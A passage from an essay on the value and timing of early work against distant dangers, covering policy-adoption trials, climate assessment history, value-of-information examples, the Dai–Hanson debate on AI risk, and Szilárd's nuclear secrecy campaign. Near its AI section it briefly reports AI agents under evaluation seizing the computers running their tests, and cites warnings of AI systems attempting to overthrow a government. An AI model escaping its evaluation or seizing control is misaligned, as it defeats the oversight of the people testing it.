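The other experiment tracked what governments did. It involved 1,818 mayors who attended a convention in 2016, shortly before starting their terms. The researchers randomly invited 881 of them to a 45-minute session on studies showing that reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes, and about 38% of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities. In the control group, 31.7% of municipalities sent reminders, and attending the session raised the chance by 10.3 percentage points. The knowledge also spread to tax officials in the mayors' administrations, who had more accurate beliefs about the letters.

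That is a large effect for 45 minutes, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. The average gain across everyone invited, including those who didn't attend, was only about 4 points. Hjort and colleagues also couldn't rule out that a recommendation alone would have worked as well as one backed by studies. Reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, and the mayors trusted the organisation that invited them, so a scientist who wants a minister to stockpile vaccines or close airports has a harder task.

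American cities were much less responsive, even to evidence they had helped to produce. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 cities had run with a team of behavioural scientists. Each trial tested changes to a letter, email or similar message, for example to get more people to pay a fine. The cities later used a tested version after only 27% of the trials. The researchers also asked 118 people, mostly academics and practitioners, to predict which trials would lead to lasting changes.

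| Type of trial | Share adopted | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The change had no effect or did harm | 25% | 11% |
| It seemed to help, but chance could explain the result | 25% | 23% |
| It clearly helped | 30% | 47% |
| The city created a new message for the trial | 12% | 30% |
| The trial altered a message the city already sent | 67% | 41% |

Cities were only slightly more likely to adopt a message if it had produced strong results in a trial, but far more likely if it was part of a communication they already sent. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to organisational inertia. If a department already sends a letter every year, someone only has to change the wording, whereas a new letter is sent again only if somebody decides to send it. Printing costs don't explain the gap, because it was similar for online messages, which cost almost nothing. Differences in how well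 cities are run don't explain it either, because it also appeared between trials within the same city. When the researchers asked city employees what would help them adopt successful messages, priority from their leaders was a key factor, while stronger evidence and simple reminders came last. The cities achieved only about a third of the improvement that adopting every successful message would have brought.

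The two studies are more consistent than they first seem, because a Brazilian mayor can order a change, while an American city employee who has seen a good result may have nobody above them who cares. When DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data, they also estimated a larger effect in municipalities that were already sending some kind of message. This suggests adding preparation for a distant danger to something officials already do regularly, such as an annual exercise or a review of emergency stocks. But in a crisis, leaders treat the problem as a priority, which they did not do for the city employees' letters, so inertia may be a weaker obstacle.

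### Climate science from 1979 to the IPCC

President Carter's Executive Office asked the US National Academy of Sciences to assess whether carbon dioxide would change the climate, according to the archive Climate Files. A small group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in July 1979 and wrote what Nicholls (2019), in *The Charney Report*, calls the first comprehensive assessment of the question. The group estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The National Research Council published the report with a foreword warning that the oceans would delay visible warming, so a government that waited to see it might wait until it was too late.

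By 1983, American experts had largely accepted Charney's findings but had not agreed on a remedy. The National Academies published a second assessment in 1982 that re-examined the findings in light of newer research. *Effects on Climate* (Smagorinsky, 1983), a chapter of a third report, opened with extracts from the first two. The full 1983 report nevertheless concluded that the evidence did not yet justify moving away from fossil fuels.

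In October 1985, scientists met in Villach, Austria. According to the International Science Council, the successor to one of the organisations behind the meeting, they concluded that people were still making investments and social decisions as if the climate would stay the same, and that this was "no longer a good assumption". They asked scientists and policymakers to start working together on possible policies. A scientific report from the same period raised the idea of a global convention and influenced *Our Common Future*, the 1987 report of the Brundtland commission on the environment.

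Two United Nations agencies and the international council of scientific unions then set up an advisory group to follow up the Villach recommendations. It first met in Geneva in July 1986, according to the notice *Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases Established Jointly by WMO, UNEP, and ICSU*. In a first-person account published by the Environmental Defense Fund, one writer recalls being deeply worried about the climate in 1985 but not knowing how to interest governments. The writer thought the group's main achievement might have been to give the subject official backing.

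The opening came in 1988, when heat and drought struck much of the United States. That June, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that global warming had begun. By the end of the year, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) existed to assess the science for governments, and in 1992 they signed a climate convention. This seems to fit Kingdon's account well, since the heat drew attention to the problem when experts already had an advisory body and the idea of a treaty to offer. People who were at Villach later described their meeting as the catalyst for the IPCC, in a *New Scientist* article quoted by the blog All Our Yesterdays. They may be right, but participants have a reason to remember their own meeting as decisive.

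The IPCC keeps governments familiar with climate research even as ministers change. Officials from member governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line, so new ministers inherit conclusions that their own country has accepted. The drawback is that policymakers can also influence the panel. *Origin and Design*, a chapter on the panel's history, notes that its intergovernmental status gave them a direct way to do so, and Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, describes the panel as walking a tightrope between science and politics.

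Familiarity has done far less to limit emissions. The air contained about 347 parts per million of carbon dioxide in August 1986 and 430 in 2026, according to All Our Yesterdays' *August 13, 1986* (2026). The pre-industrial level was about 280, so the human addition has more than doubled since the advisory group first met. More research on the central question would probably not have changed this, because the IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was still 3°C, though with a narrower range. Cairney distinguishes uncertainty from ambiguity. Evidence can reduce uncertainty about how much the planet will warm, but people who accept the same figure may still disagree about whether warming is mainly a problem of energy prices, fairness between countries or duties to future generations. Emissions might have risen faster without the early warnings, but nobody can measure by how much.

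The International AI Safety Report is an attempt to create the same kind of shared knowledge about AI. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit in Britain, more than thirty countries have nominated members of its advisory panel, and its second edition appeared in 2026. Like the IPCC, it summarises evidence and leaves the choice of policy to governments. The main finding about climate stayed the same in the nine years between Charney's report and the IPCC, but findings about what AI systems can do may be out of date within months, so the team has published updates between editions. If officials need years to absorb an idea, the more general parts of the report, such as how to judge a developer's safety tests, will probably stay useful to them longer than its account of current systems.

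### What an early warning can cost

An early warning may damage the credibility of later ones. In the invented example, the danger arrives in year 5 with probability 0.1 and in year 30 with probability 0.5. Suppose officials act on a warning half the time, and acting does equal good in either year. A warning about year 5 then achieves, on average, 5% of that good (0.1 × 0.5). If the danger doesn't come in year 5, officials may take the next warning less seriously. The early warning does more harm than good if it lowers the chance that they act on the later one from 50% to below 40%.

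It is hard to say how far trust falls after a false alarm. In 1976 the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a strain of swine flu that had appeared at an army base. The strain never spread, some people developed a paralysing illness after vaccination, and the government stopped the programme. This false alarm did not keep the government from ordering vaccine quickly when another swine flu became a pandemic in 2009.

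People who give such warnings also risk their own reputations. Cotton-Barratt noted that work on an unlikely early scenario usually looks foolish afterwards, and he thought the fear of looking silly was probably stronger than people's preference for close, concrete dangers. He also thought it should be possible to guard against losing attention for the later danger. One way is to state the odds plainly. Someone who told a minister in 2015 that there was a one in ten chance of a danger within five years can warn the minister again in 2020 more easily than someone who said the danger was coming.

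A simplified belief can also become fixed before anyone corrects it. Cairney advises people who want influence to tell officials short, persuasive stories, which are easy to remember long after the evidence has changed. In March 2020 the World Health Organization told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne. Specialists in infection control had long taught that most respiratory infections travel in large droplets that soon fall to the ground, and officials relied on what they already knew, as people do in a crisis. Researchers found that much smaller particles also carried the virus through the air, but for months official advice emphasized washing hands and surfaces more than ventilation.

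Publicizing a danger can attract people to it. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote that his group had noticed biological and chemical weapons only because its enemies repeatedly expressed concern that they were easy to make. Governments can react similarly. Leo Szilárd's warnings to the American government about a possible German atomic bomb helped start the American bomb program. This risk is greatest for weapons and other technologies that someone might want to use. It hardly arises with asteroids, since learning about them gives nobody a reason to bring one closer. Where it does arise, briefing a few officials privately may be safer than a public campaign, though the knowledge is then more likely to be lost when those officials leave.

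### Evidence that familiarity changed a decision

To show that early familiarity with an idea changed a decision, a historian would need a document from before the crisis proving that the decision-makers knew of the idea, and a record of the decision showing that they used it. The historian would also need some reason to think they would have chosen differently without it, such as the example of a similar government that did not know of the idea and did something else. Memoirs are rarely enough to establish this, because people easily overestimate how much their own advice mattered.

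Random assignment would be more convincing, but there are too few national governments. Even if every invited leader attended, a trial would need about 350 governments in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in Brazil, and the world has only about 200 countries. A pandemic also reaches most of them at the same time. Even for ordinary decisions, few organisations record whether anyone used their research. The team that ran the American trials had kept full records of the results but not of what the cities did next, so DellaVigna and colleagues had to contact every department and ask.

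It is easier to test whether prior knowledge changes decisions in local disasters such as floods, which hit hundreds of towns every year. A national agency could randomly choose which of several thousand mayors to train first, record what all of them believed before any flood, and compare how trained and untrained mayors acted when their towns flooded.

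## The value of studying the problem now

A trial with thousands of mayors would use money that the agency could otherwise spend on flood defences. It would be worth the cost only if the results led the agency to do something different, such as training every mayor or none. Likewise, the benefit of any early study of a danger comes from the better decisions that follow, so we can calculate it by comparing those decisions with the ones people would have made without the study.

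### Calculating the value of information

The *value of information* is the expected result of the best choice after learning something, minus the expected result of the best choice without it. If *a* is an action, *U* its result and *y* a possible finding, then

value of information = E[max over *a* of E(*U* | *a*, *y*)] − max over *a* of E(*U* | *a*).

In the first term, the decision-maker sees the finding before choosing and can match the action to it. In the second term, the decision-maker has to choose one action for every case. *Perfect information* reveals the truth with certainty, while *imperfect information* may be wrong. The formula leaves out the price of learning. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in a note on quasi-option value, add that nobody should pay more for information than its expected value.

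Suppose a funder plans to spend 100 on protection against a danger, at 10 a year for ten years. Only one of two possible approaches works, and each is equally likely to be the right one. A funder who picks one and sticks to it will, on average, spend 50 on the right approach. Perfect information at the start would raise this to 100, so the information is worth 50. A free study that is right 80% of the time would raise it to 80, so the study is worth 30. If the study costs 10, the funder has 90 left and spends an average of 0.8 × 90 = 72 on the right approach.

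A later study can redirect less of the money. If the funder does the study after *t* years, the expected result is

0.5 × 10*t* + 0.8 × (90 − 10*t*) = 72 − 3*t*.

| When the funder does the study | Spent on a guess beforehand | Left to spend afterwards | Expected useful units |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 90 | 72 |
| After 3 years | 30 | 60 | 63 |
| After 5 years | 50 | 40 | 57 |
| After 8 years | 80 | 10 | 48 |
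| Never | 100 | 0 | 50 |

Each year of delay reduces the study's expected benefit by 3 units, because another 10 units go to an approach with a 0.5 chance of being right instead of 0.8. After a delay of about seven years and four months, the study no longer saves more than it uses. This loss from delay is the main argument for early course setting, Ord's name for work that decides where later effort will go.

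A later study may also be more accurate. If waiting three years gave the funder a study that was right 95% of the time, the result would be 15 + 0.95 × 60 = 72, the same as with the cruder study at the start. A funder who can stop spending until the answer arrives, and use the money just as well later, has less need for an early study. Early study is therefore most useful when spending can't easily pause, as in a research field that already employs people.

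### Findings that would change nothing

If no possible finding would change a decision, studying the question is worth nothing for that decision. Suppose the funder is 85% confident in one of the two approaches. If the same study favored the other, the funder's confidence would fall to about 59%, still above half. The funder would keep to the original plan whatever the result, so paying for the study would only reduce the expected outcome from 85 units to 76.5. If the funder were initially 70% confident, a contrary result would change the plan, and the study would be barely worth its price, raising the expected outcome from 70 units to 72.

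A study comes too late for a forest if the owner has already made an irreversible choice about it, though the results may still help the owner of another forest.

Quasi-option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open because of what people will learn. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that it is distinct from the value of information. It can be larger and, at least when the choice is between full development and none, is never smaller. This is because quasi-option value is what learning is worth to someone who has decided not to develop yet, whereas the value of information is what learning is worth to someone who can choose the best plan from the start, as Fisher and Hanemann (1989) explain in *Option Value*.

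In the earlier land example, when the owner did better to develop at once, quasi-option value was 5.4 but the value of information was zero. An owner who hired a botanist because of the 5.4 would therefore be paying for a report on land they had already ploughed.

Fisher and Hanemann illustrate the difference with partly invented figures for a wild relative of maize that botanists found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Breeders might use it to produce maize that grows back every year, but only if its habitat survives. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25% chance that preserving the habitat would bring any benefit. The expected future benefits were $0.763 billion from preservation and $3.111 billion from development, yet quasi-option value was $0.328 billion.

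A government should therefore develop the land only if the immediate advantage is more than $0.328 billion. If the advantage is $0.2 billion, the prospect of learning is worth the difference, $0.128 billion. If it is $0.4 billion, the prospect is worth nothing, because the government should develop the land anyway. When nobody can estimate such figures, Fisher and Hanemann suggest asking the officials in charge how much they would pay to have the answer before their next decision.

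### Learning by waiting and learning by trying

In the maize example, people learn the same amount whether or not they develop the land. The 1985 note calls this *independent learning*, and it is a reason to wait. In *dependent learning*, people find out only by acting, which is a reason to do at least a little now. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells off California to learn whether there is enough oil to be worth extracting.

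Fisher and Hanemann thought that independent learning was more common in decisions about wild land. The main uncertainty is usually what the land is worth undeveloped, and biologists can study its plants without clearing it. Somebody still has to organise and pay for the research.

*Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) combines two kinds of learning in one model of land development. The *waiting value* is the gain from being able to decide later, when information may have arrived by itself, instead of deciding once and for all now. The *testing value* is the further gain when developing part of the land can also produce information.

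Suppose the owner in the land example would learn nothing by waiting but could learn whether the land will prove valuable by developing a tenth of it. The chance that it will is again even. Developing all the land yields 18. Developing a tenth yields 1.8, and the owner can then choose the best use for the rest, which yields 18.9 on average (0.9 × 21, the earlier value of preserving with learning). The total is 20.7, so the testing value is 2.7. Developing all the land was the best plan without the test, so the chance to test makes the owner develop much less.

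A small test may not reveal enough. Attanasi and Montesano assume that the chance of learning something rises with the amount developed, as when a company drills deeper. If developing a share *s* of the land has a chance *s* of revealing the truth, the owner's best plan is to develop three-quarters of it, and the testing value is only 0.375.

If there is also a 50% chance that the owner will learn the truth without testing, the best plan is to develop half the land, and the testing value doubles to 0.75. Attanasi and Montesano also found, to their surprise, that testing became more valuable when outside news was more likely. In this example, that happens because the prospect of news makes it more attractive to keep some land undeveloped, and a test helps only with undeveloped land. The testing value starts to fall once the chance of outside news passes 50%, and at 75% or higher the owner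 should develop nothing and wait.

### What people learn from direct work

Direct work can also test which approach is right. The funder with two approaches could skip the study and spend the first two years trying both, at a cost of 10 each. Half of that money goes to the approach that works and produces 10 useful units. If the trial identifies the right approach 95% of the time, the remaining 80 produces another 76, for a total of 86, compared with 72 from the study at the start. The trial is better as long as it identifies the right approach more than 77.5% of the time, because half of the money spent on it also buys protection.

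This partly supports the reader of Ord's essay who thought that trying things teaches lessons that theorising doesn't. In an EA Forum essay, Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson give the example of policymakers, whose interest in threats to humanity's survival is hard to judge without talking to them. But if researchers approach the wrong officials, or do it badly, governments may become less willing to take the subject seriously. The funder's trial loses its advantage if it has more than about an 18% chance of making the rest of the budget useless.

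Rozendal and colleagues therefore want more *strategy research*, which asks how best to achieve a broad goal and is close to what Ord calls course setting. They think it is less likely to do direct harm, because its recommendations are general and people have several chances to correct them before acting. They were introducing a new organisation to do this research, so they had an interest in the conclusion. But they set a demanding condition, that the research must significantly improve people's understanding of which actions are useful, pointless or harmful.

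They also expect the value of strategy research to change as a field matures. Progress is slow at first because nobody has separated the questions clearly. It speeds up once the questions are clearer, then slows again when researchers have answered the big ones or found them too hard. More effort should then go into making detailed plans and carrying them out. Researchers who keep returning to the broadest questions after this point will learn little that changes what anyone does.

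### The exchange between Wei Dai and Robin Hanson

Hanson had written that the possibility of a sudden jump was still the main reason for society to worry about AI now. In August 2017, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI, drafted *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, which listed reasons that didn't require such a jump. Property rights might not protect people from far more capable machines. Making AI share human values might be so expensive that safe systems could never catch up with unsafe ones already in use. AI might also gain control of the economy within a few years, or become good enough at persuasion to change what people want.

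Hanson replied in the comments with his usual case for waiting, including the exception for a sudden jump. For any problem that will eventually matter, he wanted a few people to follow it now and tell everyone else when it was getting close. He objected to spending more than this "minimal tracking effort" and was suspicious of calls to do so, partly because researchers in most fields think their own field deserves more money.

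Dai agreed that the right time to start depends on how hard the problem is, how much warning people will get, and how much better their tools will become. But he thought the signs that justified serious work might already have appeared. He pointed to Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who didn't think a sudden jump was very likely but still considered the work urgent. Christiano was also funding other people's research with his own money, so self-interest was a poor explanation for his view.

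When Hanson asked for the best argument that human-level AI was coming soon, Dai admitted he didn't know a really good one, but his case for starting early did not depend on it. He believed the safest ways of making AI share human values required answers to hard philosophical questions, which might take a century to find even if work began at once. Starting only after a clear ten-year warning would therefore be "pretty hopeless". Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much and expected people to do better work once they could see the actual systems. Dai saw no reason not to do both kinds of work.

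Dai and Hanson also disagreed about what a funder gains by waiting. Dai expected plenty of money for AI safety once the danger was obvious, so money saved until then would add little. Leaving a researcher idle today doesn't create extra researchers later either. Hanson answered that people must have some influence over where money or talent goes, or there would be nothing to discuss. This is true, but it doesn't show that saving is the best use of either.

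Hanson came to expect something close to a ten-year warning. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to one of his later posts, quotes his prediction that the world economy will probably enter a transition lasting roughly a decade sometime in the next few centuries. He and Dai could therefore agree about the length of the warning and still disagree about whether researchers could finish in time. Dai's case depends on the philosophical questions both needing answers and taking a long time to answer, and he offered more argument for the first claim than for the second.

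### How much early study each view supports

In a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said the right number of people working on a future problem is never zero, because only people who know the subject can judge whether the time has come to address it. He said a dozen could be fine. For thinking in general terms about what might go wrong, he thought 100 people were probably enough and 10 might be. He was more willing to accept 100 if their work also advanced an academic subject such as decision theory.

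He objected mainly to the share of attention that AI took up among the few people who think seriously about the future. He also thought it was too early to build a field, and compared doing so to asking people in the year 1000 to build one for the study of nuclear war. Even when engineers look for failures that have never happened, as they do before building a nuclear power station, they start with a detailed design.

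He suggested instead that experts list the hard problems in AI and keep track of which ones existing systems could handle, so that others would know when to begin. He had also studied data on how automated about 800 types of American job were. The factors that predicted automation had barely changed in twenty years, so a sudden change might be a useful signal. But he acknowledged that such data would track the ordinary effects of automation, not the extreme possibilities that worry people most.

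Hanson's small numbers depend on his belief that AI was at least a century away and would advance gradually. He told AI Impacts that if AI could arrive all at once, after an average wait of two centuries, the chance would be half a percent a year, which would be high enough to justify doing something. Dai didn't say how many researchers he wanted. His argument supports starting all the slow philosophical work immediately, with as many people as can contribute, and also looking for safe approaches that don't need that work.

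The value of studying a problem also depends on how much spending the study could redirect. Suppose 100 researchers cost $20 million a year. If nobody is spending money on the problem, there is nothing to redirect, and a dozen people watching for signs may be enough. But the foundation Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion to AI safety and related work in 2026. If half of that would be useful anyway, the 100 researchers would repay their cost by raising the useful share by slightly more than one percentage point. This doesn't answer Hanson's objection to the spending itself, but much more study than he proposed can be worthwhile once others have decided to spend the money.

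In the exchange, Dai quoted Christiano's estimate of a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years and a 35% chance within twenty. Hanson called these predictions "crazy extreme" and said he would happily bet against them. Christiano has since become more worried. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he warns that a swarm of AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and says that developers should probably slow down now.

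Part of his evidence is the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation. Hanson had predicted that people would see concrete signs of trouble before it was too late, and this was one. He had also told AI Impacts that it was a fine time to deal with actual problems in front of people. By that standard, work on controlling such agents is no longer early.

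### When learning goes in the wrong direction

New technical information can lead scientists' beliefs away from the right answer over time. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and Webster (2008) call this "negative learning" in their paper of the same name. They think it may have affected policy on the ozone layer, the West Antarctic ice sheet, and population and energy.

In 1979 the US National Research Council estimated that continued releases of chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer. Chemists improved their models, and by 1984 the estimate had fallen to between 2% and 4%. A year later, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Researchers traced the loss to reactions on cloud particles, which the models had left out.

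An ordinary mistake is less serious because people can allow for it. The funder's study points to the wrong approach 20% of the time, and the figure of 72 already includes those cases. Negative learning does more damage when people overestimate their evidence. If the funder believes the study is right 80% of the time but a hidden flaw reduces this to 45%, following it yields 40.5, compared with 50 for a guess. At a cost of 10, the study has to be right more than about 56% of the time to be better than guessing.

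Agreement between studies can hide a shared error. If three independent studies, each right 80% of the time, favour the same approach, the funder can be 98.5% confident in it. If all three used the same flawed model, they provide no more evidence than one. Oppenheimer and colleagues simulated negative learning about climate change, where beliefs move away from the truth as evidence arrives. They used a Bayesian model, in which people revise their probabilities consistently, and found that negative learning could lead to bad decisions and large losses. Consistent reasoning doesn't help much if every theory considered leaves out the process that matters.

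The funder could protect against a misleading study by putting a fifth of the money into the approach the study rejected. That would lower the expected result by 10.8 units if the study was as good as expected, and raise it by only 1.8 if the study was right 45% of the time. Checking the results of the work is more useful. Suppose the funder spends half of the remaining 90, sees whether the chosen approach is working, and switches if it isn't. The expected result then rises from 72 to 81 with the good study and from 40.5 to about 65 with the flawed one. This requires early results to be visible, and they often aren't when the danger is decades away.

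### Study as an excuse for delay

Someone who wants to postpone a decision can always ask for another study, even when it would not improve the result. In the example, a second study of the same quality would be useless because it could not give the funder a reason to switch approaches. If it disagreed with the first, each approach would be equally likely to be the right one. The second study would cost another 10 and reduce the expected result from 72 to 64. If the funder instead commissioned two more studies and followed the majority of the three, the chance of picking the right approach would rise to about 90%, but the cost would reduce the expected result to 63.

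Delay does more harm if the budget lapses while the funder waits. If the study takes two years and the funder loses the unspent 10 each year, the expected result is 0.8 × 70 = 56. If it takes three years, the expected result is 0.8 × 60 = 48, so the funder would have done better to guess.

In 1980 the US Congress set up a ten-year research programme on acid rain. The Reagan administration often cited the need for more research as a reason not to require cuts in sulphur emissions. The programme cost about half a billion dollars. Its main assessment appeared in 1991, too late to affect the law requiring the cuts, which Congress had passed in 1990, although officials had seen some of the findings earlier.

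An EA Forum post, *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, argues for both studying advanced AI and taking precautions against it. Precautions can make it harder to use research as an excuse for inaction, because they give people who want to go ahead a reason to finish the research quickly.

A government that commissions a study can announce beforehand which results would make it act and on what date it will decide. If officials can't name any such result, they should decide without the study.

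## What earlier efforts made ahead of a danger achieved

If a government says in advance what result would make it act, others can judge it later. People who prepared for distant dangers in the past seldom set such a clear test. Their record is still worth examining, because a formula can show the value of well-aimed early work but not how often people aim it well.

### A search for precedents

AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) describes a search for early efforts with the features that could make work on AI safety unlikely to succeed. The group collected 20 leads by searching online, asking colleagues and offering a reward for suggestions. One researcher, Rick Korzekwa, spent about half an hour on each and scored it from 0 to 10 on seven criteria. A case scored higher if people acted many years ahead of a severe, unfamiliar danger that worried few other scientists.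 It also scored higher if the solution depended on a complicated prediction, had little other use, and had to work without much feedback along the way.

The overall score is a weighted average of seven criteria. The number of years has a weight of 20 and the lack of feedback a weight of 10, out of a total of 44, so these two account for about two-thirds of the score. None of the criteria measures success, so a high score means only that a case resembles work on AI safety closely enough for its outcome to be informative.

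AI Impacts found no clear example of people taking specific action decades ahead of a danger without feedback, experience of similar problems or wider scientific concern. It counted six promising cases and described five of them. For comparison, it also scored Leó Szilárd's efforts concerning nuclear weapons and the Asilomar Conference on genetic engineering, both of which had already been studied at length.

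| Case | Score | Main weakness or doubt as a precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Szilárd's efforts | 7.24 | Comparison case |
| Alexander Fleming's warning about antibiotic resistance | 7.11 | Feedback was available throughout |
| Open Quantum Safe, a post-quantum cryptography project | 6.80 | Little information about how it began |
| Preparation for severe solar storms | 6.74 | Many scientists already worked on it |
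| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 6.14 | Unclear whether any one action showed foresight |
| Protecting the Cavendish banana from a fungus | 6.12 | Many opportunities for feedback |
| Repairing computers for the year 2000 | 5.76 | Easy to do shortly beforehand |
| Asilomar Conference | 5.70 | The danger was already immediate |
| Clair Patterson's campaign against leaded petrol | 3.74 | The problem already existed |

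AI Impacts also gives a figure of 5.6 for Asilomar. The order of the list is unreliable anyway, because Korzekwa's high estimates were on average 80% above his low ones, and more than half of the cases could have scored higher than Szilárd.

Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that people who could buy it freely might take too little and so breed resistant microbes. Researchers had already reported resistant staphylococci from patients in 1942, so AI Impacts is wrong to place his warning more than 20 years before the first documented cases of penicillin-resistant bacteria. By 1948, more than half of the strains tested at one London hospital were resistant. If Korzekwa gave Fleming credit for twenty years' notice, removing that credit would lower the score from 7.11 to about 4.0, near the bottom of the list. Fleming did foresee a problem that became much worse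 decades later, but he pictured people taking too little at home, while the early resistant strains spread mainly in hospitals, where doctors were prescribing the drug heavily.

Feedback was available in almost every case. The average score for lack of feedback was 3.8, and no case scored above 7. People preparing for Hurricane Katrina could learn from earlier hurricanes. The Swiss, who fortified their mountains against an invasion that never came, could watch which weapons and tactics worked in other countries' wars. AI Impacts suggests that feedback may be so common that people preparing for advanced AI should expect some too. It also suggests that AI may be a rare exception, because people may get only one chance to control a system more capable than they are.

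Events since 2020 support the first reading for most of the work. Developers now test safety methods on systems in everyday use, and they learned from the Hugging Face attack, which didn't end in catastrophe. But such feedback doesn't resolve Alexander's point that a design may behave well while weak and fail once it is strong.

The criteria also exclude some of the most useful early work. The groundwork for the 2020 vaccines, for example, would have scored badly because it had other uses. So having few precedents for narrowly aimed preparation doesn't show that early work in general achieves little.

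### Szilárd's patent

Szilárd was a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany. In London in 1933 he thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which one neutron strikes an atom and releases two, which strike two more atoms, and so on. He had already read *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells that imagines atomic bombs. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* lists the novel itself as a possible precedent, though it isn't clear that Wells was trying to prevent anything.

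Szilárd applied for a British patent in 1934 and asked the War Office to keep it secret. The War Office refused, but the Admiralty accepted the patent in February 1936, after he warned of bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones.

MIRI's *New report* lists the main conclusions of a 72-page study of Szilárd by Katja Grace, then a MIRI researcher, and cautions that nobody had independently checked them. Grace was unsure whether Szilárd wanted the patent to hide the idea or to bring it to the military's attention, and it did neither. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, she asked Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, who thought Szilárd had hoped that British officials would pay for research.

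The officials had good reasons not to. Nobody had yet discovered fission, in which a uranium atom splits, and the patent relied partly on particles that nobody had observed. Szilárd planned to bombard the elements with neutrons one by one, but he wanted to start with iridium, fifteen places from uranium in the periodic table. Late in 1938 he gave up and suggested that the Admiralty withdraw the patent. Within weeks he heard that chemists in Berlin had split uranium.

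According to Wellerstein, the patent helped mainly by keeping Szilárd interested, so he saw at once what fission might mean. Yet his head start in physics was small. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer independently saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week. Szilárd was further ahead on the political question of how to keep such results from dictators. In 1935 he had proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous findings only with each other.

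### The attempt to stop publication

Weart's *Scientists with a secret* uses letters, telegrams and interviews to reconstruct what happened to that proposal. A chain reaction is possible only if each splitting atom releases more than one neutron on average. In early 1939 only two groups, in New York and Paris, were doing the experiments needed to test this. In New York, Szilárd first approached Fermi, who answered "Nuts!" In February he wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris that physicists might have to withhold their results, and that he would send a cable if they agreed to. Fermi wrote to Paris two days later and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French assumed that Szilárd had dropped the idea. They published their first finding, that fission releases neutrons.

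In March German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still disliked secrecy but accepted the majority's decision, and the New York group asked the *Physical Review* to hold back its papers. Besides cabling Paris, Szilárd and his friends won support from leading British physicists, a laboratory in Washington, and Niels Bohr, who doubted that the plan would work.

The French replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because an American news release had already reported similar results. The release actually described a different and harmless effect. The French also refused because they feared that competitors would publish first, which would make it harder to raise money for research on nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded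 them.

Their next paper, published on 22 April, put the number of neutrons at between three and four. It convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and official research began in both countries. Weart judges that Szilárd's group had come "within an inch of success" and then failed disastrously.

The group did better in 1940. Szilárd withheld his own paper on reactors and persuaded Louis Turner at Princeton to hold back one that pointed the way to plutonium, the easiest route to a bomb. Fermi and a colleague had found that graphite was suitable for a reactor because carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilárd suggested keeping this secret, but he agreed after a senior physicist at Columbia University asked him to. In June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards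 making plutonium, and colleagues protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. Within weeks the committee had stopped American publication of sensitive results, without a government order.

The graphite result may have been the most important secret. German physicists measured graphite wrongly, gave up on it, and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord is less sure, because Soviet scientists published accurate figures in a prominent journal and the Germans don't seem to have noticed. Grace concluded that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that this may have made little difference because the project was far behind for other reasons. Secrecy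 also alerted Soviet scientists, who guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when the names of well-known physicists disappeared from the journals.

Wellerstein told Grace that this campaign was Szilárd's most important contribution, because it made physicists think seriously about security. Between 1939 and 1943 their voluntary censorship gradually turned into military secrecy. Most of those involved expected the secrecy to end soon after the war, but it became permanent.

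Szilárd devised his scheme in 1935, but it worked only once Germany was overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. Having a plan ready helped, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would suggest, but devising it five years early had done little to win over other physicists.

### The letter to Roosevelt

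In August 1939 Szilárd and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might make atomic bombs, and suggested that America pursue them too. Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail. Germany decided against a full-scale effort in 1942. Some critics therefore argue that the Allied scientists were not in a race, and that by promoting the project and working on it they brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade.

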